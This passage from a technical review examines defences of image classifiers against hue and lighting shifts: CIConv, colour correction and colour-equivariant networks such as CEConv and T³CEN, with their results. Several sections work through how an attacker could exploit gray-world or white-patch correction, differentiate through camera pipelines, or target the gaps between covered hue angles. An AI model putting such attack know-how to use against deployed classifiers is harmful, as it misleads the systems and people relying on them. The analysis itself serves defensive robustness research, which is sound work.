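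CIConv fails on CIFAR. It lowered accuracy on the original images by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 32 on CIFAR-100, and the ordinary network still beat it under hue shifts. The missing colour can't explain this, because grayscale networks lose at most about 4 points on CIFAR-10. The choice of classes can't explain it either, because CIConv lowered accuracy by only 3 points on STL-10, which has almost the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but images three times as wide.

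That leaves image size as the most likely explanation. A smoothing filter with σ = 1 spans about six pixels, which is nearly a fifth of the width of a CIFAR image but under 3% of the width of the 224-pixel crops used for the larger datasets. A frog's eye in a CIFAR image may be only two pixels across, so a six-pixel edge detector blurs it into its surroundings. The edge map also drops the direction of each change, so the network can't tell a dark spot on a light background from a light spot on a dark one. In a large photograph, the network can use other detail to make up for this, but a CIFAR image, with only 1,024 pixels, has much less of it.

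This explanation is plausible but untested. The CIFAR networks also had a different design (ResNet-44 instead of ResNet-18), and the poor result on Oxford Pets shows that CIConv can also do badly on large pictures, perhaps because breeds differ in the colour and shading of their fur. Enlarging the CIFAR images before they enter the layer would be a simple test. Until someone runs it, a defender with small images should expect CIConv to lose far more accuracy than it protects.

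### Turning the correction against the classifier

None of these tests used tints chosen by an attacker. An attacker who knows about the correction step can target it, and gray-world correction makes this easy because every pixel influences the correction factors applied to every other pixel.

Suppose the three channels of an image each have a mean of 100, and the attacker paints a pure red border, (255, 0, 0), over 10% of the area. If the covered part was average in colour, the new means are

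- red: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 255 = 115.5
- green and blue: 0.9 × 100 = 90

The correction brings the means of all three channels to their average, 98.5. It multiplies red by 98.5/115.5 = 0.85 and green and blue by 98.5/90 = 1.09 everywhere in the picture. A grey pixel of (100, 100, 100) in the middle of the object becomes (85, 109, 109), a dull cyan. If the border covered 30% of the area, the red factor would be less than half the other two.

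To a person, the attacker's image looks like an ordinary photograph in a red frame. Without the defence, the classifier would have received the object in its true colours. The correction shifts those colours in response to the frame, which lets the attacker recolour the object without editing it.

White-patch correction is even easier to manipulate. If the highest value in each channel is 200, a single pixel of pure red raises the red maximum to 255, and the correction then lowers red by 22% relative to green and blue across the whole image. A defender can make these attacks harder, for instance by excluding extreme colours when computing the means, but the attacker can respond with a paler tint over a larger area.

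The attacker doesn't need to add colour. If half of an image is reddish, (150, 50, 50), and the other half is greenish blue, (50, 150, 150), each channel has a mean of 100 and gray-world correction leaves the image unchanged. Suppose the attacker then halves the brightness of the reddish half, to (75, 25, 25). No hue or saturation has changed, but the channel means are now 62.5, 87.5 and 87.5, so the correction multiplies red by 1.27 and the other two channels by 0.90. The defence has turned a change in brightness into a change in colour, which gives an attacker who can only alter brightness some control over hue.

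Neural networks that estimate the colour of the light have a related weakness, as their estimates can get worse when only the light's position and strength change. Xie and colleagues rendered 20 artificial scenes in which the colour of the light stayed fixed while a lamp moved and the background light varied in strength. They trained six estimators on half of the lamp positions and tested them on the other half. The estimators' average errors were 0.12 to 0.79 degrees in training and 0.81 to 2.96 degrees in testing. Brightness may not explain all of this increase, because networks normally do somewhat worse on new images and moving a lamp also moves the shadows.

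An attacker could use a procedure from the same work almost unchanged. It adjusts a 32-piece brightness curve to increase the estimator's error, while keeping the ratio of red to green to blue at every pixel. Xie and colleagues used it to make harder training images, which reduced the estimators' errors on ordinary photographs by 5% on average. They state that they were not trying to defend against malicious attacks, and that nobody had explored the vulnerability of such estimators before.

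A white-box attacker can also compute gradients through the correction, as Laidlaw and Feizi did through grayscale conversion. If g is the correction and f the classifier, the attacker uses the gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to the image x. Gray-world uses only means and multiplications, and CIConv and the neural estimators were built to be trained with gradients, so the attacker can differentiate through all of them.

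Some corrections are harder to differentiate. Manufacturers usually keep the workings of a camera's processing chip secret, and *All You Need is RAW* (2021), which proposes camera processing as a defence, points out that the chip's steps have no usable gradients. This offers little protection, because Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, got around it by training a neural network to imitate the chip and using the imitation's gradients.

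Phan and colleagues' first imitation of the chip produced pictures that looked right, but attacks computed through it often failed on the real hardware. They then ran attacked versions of the target images through the chip and trained the imitation further on the results, which made it accurate for the specific kind of change the attack makes. With the refined imitation, they fooled the classifier behind one chosen camera chip 92% of the time, while aiming to leave other cameras with the same classifier unaffected. This shows that hiding the correction inside hardware won't stop a determined attacker, but the figure can't be attributed to white balance alone, because the attack added small changes to the raw sensor data and went through the whole processing chain.

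No published attack seems to target white balance specifically as a classifier's defence. The nearest work uses photographic adjustments to attack. *RetouchUAA* (2023), for example, searches for a sequence of retouching steps that fools a network while the picture still looks natural. The examples above with the border and the darkened half show what an attacker can do to the corrected image, but nobody appears to have measured how often the classifier then gives a wrong label.

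CIConv is harder to manipulate by changing distant parts of an image, because it compares each pixel only with its neighbours. Adding a red border affects the edges in the middle of the picture only through the final rescaling, which depends on the whole image. CIConv's weak point is probably its division by brightness. A step of one level at a brightness of 10 produces the same ratio as a step of ten levels at a brightness of 100, so faint noise in the shadows could produce strong false edges. Neither of the two studies that tested the layer reports its accuracy under this kind of attack.

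## How does a colour-equivariant network work?

White balance and CIConv change or discard an image's colours before it reaches the network's main layers. A colour-equivariant network keeps the colours and searches for each pattern in several hues at once. Lengyel and colleagues introduced the best-known design, CEConv (colour equivariant convolution), in 2023. CEConv treats hue much as an ordinary convolutional network treats position.

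### From convolution to group convolution

An ordinary convolutional layer places a filter at each position in the image, multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath, and adds up the products. If f_c(y) is the value of channel c at position y, and ψ is the filter, the output at position x is

[f ⋆ ψ](x) = Σ_y Σ_c f_c(y) · ψ_c(y − x)

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. If an object moves ten pixels to the right, the layer's response to it moves by the same amount, so the layer is equivariant to changes of position. A network that learns what a wheel looks like in one corner can therefore recognise it in the others.

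Convolution doesn't provide this for other changes. If someone turns the picture by 90 degrees, a filter for horizontal edges no longer responds to the same edges. Group convolution, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, solves this by also applying transformed copies of each filter. For quarter-turns, the layer uses every filter in four orientations and produces four maps. Turning the picture moves the response from one map to the next. The general formula has one output for each transformation g in the group:

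[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y Σ_c f_c(y) · ψ_c(g⁻¹y)

Here g⁻¹ is the transformation that undoes g. If g is a shift by x, then g⁻¹y is y − x, and the formula becomes ordinary convolution.

A hue shift changes pixels' values but doesn't move them the way a quarter-turn does. CEConv therefore has to make copies of a filter that differ in colour.

### Turning a filter to another hue

A filter in the first layer has three weights at each position, one each for red, green and blue, so it can be rotated in RGB space just like a colour. The greys lie on the diagonal of that space, from black to white, and hue is the direction around the diagonal. CEConv divides the full circle into n equal steps. Step k is a rotation by θ = 360k/n degrees about the diagonal, and its matrix H_n(k) has these entries:

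| | Old R | Old G | Old B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New R | cos θ + a | a − b | a + b |
| New G | a + b | cos θ + a | a − b |
| New B | a − b | a + b | cos θ + a |

where a = (1 − cos θ)/3 and b = (sin θ)/√3.

At 120 degrees, a and b are both 1/2 and cos θ is −1/2. Every entry of the matrix is then 0 or 1, so it only swaps the channels. Red moves to green, green to blue, and blue to red. The colour (200, 50, 50) becomes (50, 200, 50).

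The first layer applies every filter in all n hues:

[f ⋆ ψ](x, k) = Σ_y f(y) · H_n(k)ψ(y − x)

Now f(y) stands for all three values of the pixel, and the dot means multiplying matching channels and adding the products. The published formula also has a sum over channels. *Beyond RGB* (Abbring, van den Bos and colleagues), a student reproduction of the work, points out that this sum conflicts with the dot product and removes it. The correction doesn't affect the proof below.

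For example, a filter that covers a single pixel and has the weights (1, −½, −½) responds positively to red and negatively to green and blue. With n = 3, its copies are (−½, 1, −½) and (−½, −½, 1).

| Pixel | Red copy | Green copy | Blue copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (200, 50, 50) | 150 | −75 | −75 |
| Green (50, 200, 50) | −75 | 150 | −75 |
| Yellow (200, 200, 50) | 75 | 75 | −150 |

Changing the pixel from red to green moves the three responses along by one place.

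### Why the first layer is equivariant

The proof rests on one property of rotations. If two arrows turn together, their dot product stays the same. Turning the image by m hue steps therefore has the same effect on the product as turning the filter back by m steps:

H(m)f · ψ = f · H(m)⁻¹ψ

Suppose the picture moves by t and its hue turns by m steps. The output at position x and hue k is now

Σ_y H(m)f(y − t) · H(k)ψ(y − x)

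Moving the rotation onto the filter, and counting positions from the object's new place, gives

Σ_y f(y) · H(m)⁻¹H(k)ψ(y − (x − t))

Turning forward by k steps and back by m is the same as turning by k − m, so H(m)⁻¹H(k) = H(k − m), and the sum equals

[f ⋆ ψ](x − t, k − m)

This is the output for the original picture, moved by t in position and m places in hue, which is what equivariance requires.

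The rotation works only if the diagonal stays in place. Networks usually normalise their input by subtracting a separate mean from each channel and dividing by a separate spread, which would distort the rotation. Lengyel and colleagues instead use one mean and one spread for all three channels, and report that this made no difference to performance.

### The later layers

After the first layer, the features are no longer colours, so there is nothing for the rotation matrix to act on. But a hue shift of the picture now simply moves the responses around a ring of n places. The later layers can use filters with n places of their own, and make the copies by moving the weights around the ring:

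[f ⋆ ψ](x, k) = Σ_y Σ_r Σ_c f_c(y, r) · ψ_c(y − x, (r − k) mod n)

Here r runs over the n hues, and "mod n" makes the count wrap around at the end.

The door filters from the first section gave the responses 9, 1, 1 for a red car and 1, 9, 1 for a green one. Suppose a filter in the next layer has the hue weights 2, 1, 0. For the red car, its output is 2 × 9 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 19. The filter's two copies have the weights 0, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 2, and their outputs are 3 and 11. For the green car, the three outputs are 11, 19 and 3, which are the red car's outputs moved along by one place.

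Each filter has a weight for every hue, so it can respond to a combination of colours, such as a yellow centre with purple petals. Each copy of the filter responds to the same combination with every hue shifted by the same amount around the colour circle.

A simpler design runs an ordinary network on several hue-shifted copies of the whole picture and combines the results at the end. Lengyel and colleagues tried this, but their first experiments were not promising. In theory, building the copies into every layer has the advantage of letting the network treat objects of different colours in one picture separately.

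### Pooling turns equivariance into invariance

The network makes the label independent of hue by keeping only the largest of the n responses for each feature, usually just before the final classification layer.

The protection against hue shifts comes from this pooling step. When Lengyel and colleagues removed it and passed all the hue copies to the final layer, the network responded to hue shifts like an ordinary one. Pooling also removes information that some tasks need. On a test with 30 classes, each a digit in one of three colours, the network scored 91.35% without pooling and 29.43% with it. A network that identified every digit correctly but chose the colour at random would score about 33%.

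The network's response can change a lot between the covered angles. In the filter example, the largest response is 150 for both the red and green pixels but only 75 for the yellow one, which is 60 degrees from red. An attacker facing a network with three hue copies would therefore try angles near 60, 180 and 300 degrees first. For the same reason, a pooled network retains some colour information, and Lengyel and colleagues observed that it can distinguish small colour differences.

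### Why hybrid networks stop early

A ResNet has up to four stages, each a block of layers, and CEConv can replace the ordinary convolutions in all of them or only in the first few. In a hybrid network, which uses CEConv only in the first few stages, the pooling comes right after the last CEConv stage and the remaining layers are ordinary. These later layers receive the same input whichever of the n hues the picture has, so the network stays invariant.

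Rafegas and colleagues found that colour-selective neurons are most common in the early layers, which is one reason to stop early. Lengyel and colleagues also argue that the later layers should be free to learn features tied to a particular colour. This argument is hard to reconcile with early pooling, which leaves the later layers unable to distinguish a red object from the same object in green. At most, they could use the finer differences that pooling preserves.

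The best number of CEConv stages seems to depend on the dataset. Lengyel and colleagues measured how colour-selective an ordinary network's neurons became when trained on each dataset. They found that datasets with high selectivity, such as Flowers-102, gained from using CEConv up to the late stages. Abbring and colleagues repeated this on two datasets and found smaller effects. They concluded that CEConv helped significantly only on the colour-selective dataset, and only with colour jitter.

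The third reason is cost. With n hues, a later layer has n copies of each filter, and each copy is n times as deep, so a direct implementation needs n² times as many calculations. CEConv reduces this by splitting each filter into a spatial pattern, which all hues share, and a set of weights that mix the hues. For filters that are w pixels wide, and an unchanged number of channels, the work grows by a factor of

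n + n²/w²

and the number of parameters by 1 + n/w². With three hues and 3 × 3 filters, that means four times the work instead of nine, and a third more parameters. With ten hues, the work grows about 21-fold.

To compare networks fairly, Lengyel and colleagues kept the number of parameters roughly constant by giving the CEConv versions fewer channels. The table shows the result for a ResNet-18 with three hues. An operation here is one multiplication and one addition.

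| Stages with CEConv | Operations, billions | Channels (width) | Parameters, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.59 | 64 | 11.69 |
| 1 | 5.66 | 63 | 11.38 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 63 | 11.57 |
| 3 | 8.80 | 61 | 11.54 |
| 4 | 10.32 | 55 | 11.79 |

The full version needs 2.9 times as many operations as the ordinary network, and the two-stage hybrid needs about twice as many. Abbring and colleagues found that the full version took about 2.3 times as long as an ordinary network to process the test images. The full version also loses about a seventh of its channels, which leaves less room for features unrelated to hue. On ImageNet, it was about 3 points less accurate than the two-stage hybrid on unaltered images.

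More hues would narrow the gaps between the covered angles, but with a fixed number of parameters, the network would have even fewer channels. Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2026 with a related network on coloured digits. Its error was 1.96% with four hues and 9.19% with twenty.

### Colours that don't exist

Adding hues also causes a problem that the three-hue version avoids. At 60 degrees, a is 1/6 and b is 1/2, so the matrix entries are 2/3 and −1/3. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), becomes

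(2/3 × 255, 2/3 × 255, −1/3 × 255) = (170, 170, −85)

No pixel can have a blue value of −85, so a program has to clip the colour to (170, 170, 0). Clipping makes the rotation impossible to undo. Rotating (170, 170, 0) back by 60 degrees gives roughly (227, 57, 57), a paler red than the original.

In a network with six hues, for example, the filter (1, −½, −½) has a response of 255 to pure red. The copy of the filter at 60 degrees has the weights (½, ½, −1). Its response to the unclipped rotated colour, (170, 170, −85), is also 255, consistent with the proof, but clipping the colour to (170, 170, 0) reduces the response to 170.

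The two research groups disagree about the cause of the problem. Yang and colleagues, in the 2024 study that compared colour and grayscale training, say that CEConv produces invalid RGB values in its filters and projects them back into the valid range. Lengyel and colleagues say that the shifted pictures are clipped and the filters don't reproduce that clipping. The second explanation fits the example better, because filter weights can be negative and don't need clipping.

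With more than three hues, CEConv's accuracy peaked at each covered angle, but the peaks had different heights. They became equal when Lengyel and colleagues shifted the hues of the test images without clipping the pixel values, which also indicates that clipping caused the difference. Skipping the clipping isn't a practical fix, because real image files can't store negative values.

### Two kinds of hue shift

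Even without clipping, a rotation in RGB is not the same as a hue shift in HSV. Take the red (200, 50, 50) at 60 degrees:

| Method | Result | Sum of R, G and B | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (200, 50, 50) | 300 | 200 |
| Rotation in RGB | (150, 150, 0) | 300 | 150 |
| Hue shift in HSV | (200, 200, 50) | 450 | 200 |

The rotation keeps the sum of the channels, while the HSV shift keeps the largest and smallest values. The two methods produce the same image only at multiples of 120 degrees, where both just reorder the channels, although Abbring and colleagues state that the images are the same without this restriction.

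The difference matters for defence because Hosseini and Poovendran's attack shifts hue in HSV. In this example the two results differ by 50 in every channel, a pure change in brightness. That change doesn't affect the output of the filter (1, −½, −½), because its weights add up to zero, but it does affect a filter that uses only the red channel. The 60-degree copy of this second filter gives 200 for the rotated colour, the same as the original filter gives for the original red, but 250 for the HSV-shifted colour.

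Abbring and colleagues found a larger mismatch of this kind when they built a hue-equivariant network in CIELAB, where hue is also an angle. When they shifted the images' hue by 120 degrees in CIELAB, the network did as well as on the originals. When they shifted it by the same angle in RGB or HSV, the network did only slightly better than an ordinary one. A defender therefore has to match the colour space in which the attacker shifts hue, as well as the angle.

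### Shifting the picture instead of the filters

Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette's repair, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, leaves the filters alone and shifts the picture. It works in HSL, a relative of HSV that replaces value with luminance, the average of the largest and smallest of R, G and B. The lifting layer makes N copies of the image f, each with a different hue shift h_j:

lifted image at position x, copy j = (hue of f(x) + h_j, saturation of f(x), luminance of f(x))

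With four copies, a picture becomes a stack with its hue turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Hue wraps around at the end of the circle, so every copy is a valid picture and nothing needs clipping. If someone turns the original's hue by 90 degrees, the stack contains the same four pictures, each moved by one place. Later layers use the same cyclic filters as CEConv. A hue shift in HSL leaves the largest and smallest channel values unchanged, so it produces the same colour as a hue shift in HSV and matches the 2018 attack.

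CEConv's arrangement doesn't work if the filters are shifted in HSV or HSL. Shifting the hue there means adding an angle and wrapping around, which is not a rotation of the pixel's three numbers, so the step in the proof that moves the change from the image to the filter fails. When Abbring and colleagues tried shifting the filters this way, accuracy peaked only at the original hue. It peaked at 0, 120 and 240 degrees when they shifted the images instead.

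Yang and colleagues compared the two designs by their equivariance error:

|f(shifted image) − shifted f(image)| / |f(shifted image) + shifted f(image)|

Here f is the network's feature map, and an error of zero means the features moved exactly as they should. In the example with clipped red, the response was 170 instead of 255, so the error was 85/425 = 0.2. With four hues, the HSL design's error was less than a thousandth of CEConv's.

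They also rotated the hues of images by some angle and then back. The HSL method restored the images almost perfectly, but the RGB rotation left an error of over 7% for every number of hues except one and three.

The size of the improvement depends on the definition of a hue shift. The error formula uses the HSL shift, which the new layer reproduces by construction. CEConv would have some error on this measure even without clipping, because it was built for a different rotation. It would probably have the lower error if the formula used unclipped RGB rotations instead. But the HSL measure is more relevant to defence, since attackers have to submit valid images and the best-known attack uses HSV.

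### Saturation and luminance

The HSL design can also make copies that differ in saturation or luminance. A layer with three saturation levels, for example, receives the picture with its saturation lowered, unchanged and raised. Yang and colleagues treat these shifts like movements along a line:

new saturation = min(old saturation + s, maximum)

Clipping at the ends of this line makes the method only approximate. For example, raising saturations of 0.8 and 0.95 by 0.3 clips both to 1, and then lowering them by 0.3 gives 0.7 for both.

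Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, describes hue shifts as a group but clipped saturation changes as only a monoid, meaning that they can be combined but not always undone. Yang and colleagues' proof that their saturation shifts behave like a group covers only upward shifts. The proof fails when a downward shift follows a clipped upward one, and their three-level network uses a downward shift.

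The features have a similar problem. When the picture's saturation changes by one step, the responses should move by one place, but the response at one end is lost and the place at the other end is left empty, so the method fills it with zeros. Yang and colleagues (2026) identify this padding as the main source of the error, which averaged 0.445 for networks with 3 to 15 saturation levels. For a single positive response, an error of that size would mean that it was either 2.6 times its correct value or the correct value divided by 2.6. More levels reduce the error, because the empty place is a smaller part of the whole, but they also leave fewer channels.

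The size of the steps also matters. Abbring and colleagues used shifts of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 on a saturation scale from 0 to 1, and their network did not become equivariant. They reasonably suspected clipping, since a shift of −1 turns every picture grey and a shift of 1 makes every pixel fully saturated. Yang and colleagues chose steps to suit the saturation range of their data and tried values as small as 0.05.

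Luminance works the same way and has the same problem at both ends of its range. A luminance shift also doesn't quite match the brightness changes that attackers use. Adding 50 to every channel of (200, 50, 50) gives (250, 100, 100). Raising the HSL luminance by 50 and keeping the saturation gives about (223, 127, 127), because HSL saturation depends on luminance. So a luminance-equivariant layer would cover the simplest brightness attack only roughly.

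### Bending the line into a circle

Yang and colleagues' 2026 network, T³CEN, removes the ends of the line by placing saturation and luminance on circles too. For saturation on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule amounts to

saturation = ½ + ½ sin θ

and a shift now means adding to the angle θ. A saturation of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees. With four copies, a quarter-circle apart, the layer receives saturations of 0.75, 0.93, 0.25 and 0.07. Another quarter-turn moves these four values along by one place, and nothing needs clipping or padding. The average saturation error fell from 0.445 to 0.00000466, which the researchers attribute to rounding in the computer.

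The equivariance is nearly perfect, but it applies to an unusual kind of saturation shift. Repeated quarter-turns of the circle take a saturation of 0.75 up to 0.93 and then down to 0.25, unlike a photo editor's saturation slider. An attacker who adds 0.2 to every pixel's saturation moves a pixel at 0.5 by about 24 degrees and one at 0.75 by about 34 degrees, so no single turn matches the attack.

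A second difficulty is that an image file stores only the saturation, and every saturation except the two extremes corresponds to two angles. A value of 0.93 could mean 60 or 120 degrees. If the layer starts from the wrong angle, the copies come out in a different order.

The tests on photographs confirm that the network is not exactly invariant to ordinary edits, which still raise its error. Lowering the saturation of Caltech-101 images by 0.5 raised the error of the version with four saturation levels from 36.67% to 42.24%. Lowering the luminance of CIFAR-10 images by 0.5 raised the error of the version with four luminance levels from 9.46% to 25.33%. The design still helps, since an ordinary network had an error of 36.79% on the same darkened images.

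### Other designs

Cotogni and Cusano proposed a different design, offset-equivariant networks, in 2022. Lengyel and colleagues describe these networks as constraining the weights so that adding a constant to the input channels adds the same constant to the output scores. If the network first takes the logarithm of each channel, multiplying red by 1.2 becomes adding log 1.2. The network is then equivariant to the von Kries tints that white balance tries to remove, without estimating the colour of the light.

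Quaternion networks store a pixel's three channels in one quaternion, a number with four parts, and use a form of convolution adapted to quaternions. Lengyel and colleagues credit them with moderate improvements in classifying images and filling in missing parts, but don't class them as equivariant.

The most recent proposal adds the structure to an already trained network. Sun rendered objects in many hues and recorded how the features of existing vision networks changed around the hue circle. Between 84% and 88% of the variation consisted of simple waves that repeat once or twice per turn, and different shapes shared much of this pattern. The pattern was even stronger in an untrained network, so training isn't its main source.

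Sun then trained a small add-on that converts the features into three parts. When the hue turns by some angle, the first part should stay the same, the second should turn by that angle, and the third by twice that angle. This design has no gaps between covered hues, unlike a network with n copies. The add-on identified the hue of unfamiliar synthetic shapes with a median error of 3.4 degrees. This tested how well it reads colour under ordinary conditions. A defence would also need it to stay accurate on images chosen by an attacker to mislead it.

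## How well do colour-equivariant networks withstand hue changes?

Lengyel and colleagues' 30-class digit test requires a network to name both a handwritten digit and its colour. The digits are red, green or blue on a grey background. The training set has 1,514 images, about 50 per class on average, but some classes are much rarer than others, so a network might train on many red fours and only a few blue ones. The test set has 250 images of every class.

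| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, on grayscale images | 24.19% |
| CEConv with pooling | 29.43% |
| Ordinary, in colour | 71.59% |
| CEConv without pooling | 91.35% |

A network that has to guess the colour can reach only about 33% accuracy, so the grayscale network's 24.19% means it recognised the digit itself about 73% of the time, and the pooled network's 29.43% means it did so about 88% of the time. Converting to grayscale apparently lost some shape information as well as the colours. Lengyel and colleagues explain that the pooled network was better at separating the digit from its background, which is hard in grayscale if the two have similar greys.

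CEConv without pooling beat the ordinary colour network by 20 points, and the lead was largest on the rare classes. Because it shares filters across colours, training on red fours also helps it recognise blue ones. Giving the rare classes more weight during training did not significantly change the results.

This experiment shows what a defender gives up by removing colour when the task needs it, but it doesn't test robustness. Turning a red four blue changes the correct label, so it isn't a recolouring attack. The version that scored 91.35% also lacks the pooling that protects against hue shifts.

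In a second experiment, each of the ten digits had its own typical hue, 36 degrees from the next, and the hue of each image varied randomly around it. Colour alone identifies the digit when there is no variation, but becomes useless when the variation is very large. CEConv without pooling beat the ordinary network at every level of variation. Once the standard deviation reached 48 degrees, the pooled version did even better, because colour had become mostly noise.

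An attacker who can choose the hue makes colour useless in the same way, but only after training, so colour would still appear useful in the training images. A defender who expects hue attacks should therefore pool even if the unpooled network scores higher on a clean test set.

In this experiment, the grayscale network's accuracy fell from 89.89% to 79.94% as the hues became random. It received no colour, so it must have learned something about hue from brightness, presumably because different hues convert to different greys.

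### Photographs with shifted hues

The hue-shift test used for CIConv on photographs also included CEConv networks with three hues and pooling. The "shifted" columns below again give averages over the whole colour circle. The last three networks were also trained with colour jitter. Flowers-102 contains 102 kinds of flower.

| Network | Flowers-102, original | Flowers-102, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
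|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.79% | 13.41% | 69.71% | 54.72% |
| CEConv in two stages | 68.38% | 33.32% | 70.02% | 62.26% |
| CEConv in all stages | 68.18% | 33.33% | 66.85% | 56.90% |
| Ordinary, jitter | 68.75% | 68.44% | 69.37% | 67.10% |
| CEConv in two stages, jitter | 71.72% | 71.44% | 69.42% | 68.74% |
| CEConv in all stages, jitter | 74.17% | 73.86% | 65.57% | 64.52% |

Without jitter, CEConv was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary network on hue-shifted flowers, but the shifts still halved its accuracy. On ImageNet, hue shifts lowered the two-stage hybrid's accuracy by about 8 points, compared with 15 for the ordinary network. Neither version lost accuracy on the original flowers, and the hybrid lost none on the original ImageNet images.

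Adding jitter raised the ordinary network's accuracy on hue-shifted flowers by 55 points, whereas switching to CEConv without jitter raised it by 20. Jitter also reduced the two-stage hybrid's lead over the ordinary network on hue-shifted images, from 7.5 points to 1.6 on ImageNet and from 13.6 to 0.3 on Oxford Pets. On Stanford Cars and Caltech-101, the ordinary network with jitter was slightly ahead.

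The flower results are the strongest case for combining colour equivariance with jitter. With jitter, the full CEConv network scored more than 5 points higher than the ordinary network on both original and hue-shifted images. But CIConv with jitter did slightly better than both, so these results don't show that an equivariant design is the best choice, even for flowers.

Augmentation that raises clean accuracy doesn't necessarily help against hue shifts. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the ordinary network's accuracy on the original flowers to 75.49%, but the network scored only 15.99% on hue-shifted flowers. CEConv with AugMix scored 78.10% on the original flowers and 41.43% on the shifted ones.

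On ImageNet, adding CEConv to more stages made the network less robust. Without jitter, average accuracy on hue-shifted images fell from 63.02% with one CEConv stage to 62.26% with two, 60.95% with three and 56.90% with four. Part of this decline came from lower clean accuracy, because the networks had fewer channels, but the drop caused by the hue shifts also grew, from 7 points to 10. This is possibly because the hybrids pool earlier, so less colour information reaches their later layers. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation, and each result comes from a single training run.

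Yang and colleagues, who introduced the HSL design in 2024, measured its error on clean images from several of the same datasets. With four hues, the error fell from 25.41% to 20.38% on Stanford Cars and from 31.52% to 27.39% on Oxford Pets. It rose by about 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10, 2 on STL-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. Sharing filters across hues seems to help most when classes differ in fine detail and colour varies within each class, as with car models.

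### Unfamiliar hues, tissue samples and lighting

The same study's hue experiment also used digits, but labelled them by shape alone. The training digits had random hues between 0 and 240 degrees. The networks were tested on new digits in that range and on digits with hues between 240 and 360 degrees.

| Network | Error, familiar hues | Error, unfamiliar hues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.54% | 57.38% |
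| HSL design, three hues | 1.79% | 1.81% |
| HSL design, four hues | 1.97% | 2.08% |
| CEConv, three hues | 1.79% | 1.83% |
| CEConv, four hues | 3.04% | 3.09% |

The hue change barely affected the equivariant networks, but the test is ideally suited to them. A hue of 300 degrees is outside the training range, but 180 and 60 degrees are inside it, exactly one and two steps of 120 degrees away. For a pooled network with three hues, every test colour is therefore equivalent to one it was trained on. A harder test would train the network on a narrow band of hues around red and then test it on yellow, which is halfway between two covered angles.

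The table includes results from a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which introduced T³CEN. The spread across training runs is in brackets. For saturation, Yang and colleagues used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals whose equipment and procedures give the samples different colours. They trained the networks on images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another.

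| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 28.91% (7.58) |
| CEConv, three hues | 28.76% (9.93) |
| HSL design, three saturation levels | 16.08% (2.68) |
| HSL design, four hues and three saturation levels | 19.06% (4.92) |
| T³CEN, four saturation levels | 12.11% (2.19) |
| T³CEN, four luminance levels | 21.88% (2.28) |

Saturation equivariance nearly halved the error in 2024 and more than halved it in 2026. Hue equivariance made almost no difference, probably because the hospitals' images differed mainly in saturation. A laboratory that can measure how its images vary can choose a network to match, but an attacker can pick any change the network doesn't cover.

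In the 2026 study, Yang and colleagues also lowered the saturation or luminance of ordinary photographs by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared T³CEN with networks trained on altered images. They say T³CEN was consistently better, but their figures are more mixed. For lower saturation, the version with four saturation levels beat every augmented network on three of the six datasets. On Caltech-101, an ordinary network trained with AugMix beat it by nearly 7 points.

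T³CEN did better against darkening, where the version with four luminance levels beat every augmented network on five of the six datasets. Its error rates were still high, reaching 81.42% on Stanford Cars. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because if the program subtracts 0.5 and clips the result, everything darker than mid-grey turns black and parts of the object disappear.

A comparison on small NORB, a set of grayscale pictures of toys under different lighting, needs more caution. The networks were trained on pictures taken in medium light and tested on dim and bright ones. In the 2024 study, the HSL network with three luminance levels had an error of 18.45% in dim light and 25.14% in bright light. The 2026 study gives 34.83% and 36.43% for what appears to be the same network, although its figures for the ordinary ResNet-18 are identical to the earlier ones. T³CEN with three levels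 had errors of 14.42% and 31.53%, which are lower than the HSL network's in both conditions by the 2026 figures, but only in dim light by the 2024 figures.

### What an attacker could do between the covered angles

The hue results for photographs are averages across hue angles, but an attacker wouldn't choose an angle at random. A pooled CEConv network with three hues is most accurate at −120, 0 and 120 degrees, so an attacker would choose an angle between these, where accuracy falls. Lengyel and colleagues show the accuracy at individual angles only in graphs and don't give a number for the worst angle, but the averages give some idea of how low it is.

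Suppose accuracy falls in a straight line from each peak to a low point halfway to the next. The average is then midway between the highest and lowest values, so

lowest accuracy = 2 × average − accuracy at the peak

For the two-stage hybrid on ImageNet without jitter, the straight-line estimate of the lowest accuracy is 2 × 62.26 − 70.02 = 54.5%, about the same as the ordinary network's average. For the full network on Flowers-102, the estimate is 2 × 33.33 − 68.18 = −1.5%, which is impossible. The real Flowers-102 curve must drop steeply near the peaks and then level out, with a low point between zero and 33%. The straight line is only a guess for ImageNet too, and rounder peaks would mean deeper dips.

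More hues or some jitter can reduce the accuracy dips between the covered hues. With n evenly spaced hues, every angle is within 180/n degrees of a covered one, which is 60 degrees for three hues and 18 for ten. Lengyel and colleagues tried 2 to 10 hues on Flowers-102 and found that more hues improved both robustness and clean accuracy, although the best number depends on the dataset.

They also found that a three-hue network needs less jitter than an ordinary one. Jitter of strength 0.1 widened the peaks, and raising it above 0.2 made no further difference. If these strengths are fractions of the hue circle, as is usual in PyTorch, which they used, 0.2 is 72 degrees, just enough to reach the middle of each gap. An ordinary network has only one peak and needs jitter of 180 degrees in both directions to cover the circle.

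A network can be equally accurate at every hue angle and still have low accuracy under attack. For example, if a network tested at 36 angles misclassifies each picture at exactly one of them, and the failures are spread evenly, its accuracy is 97% at every angle. But an attacker who tries all 36 succeeds on every picture.

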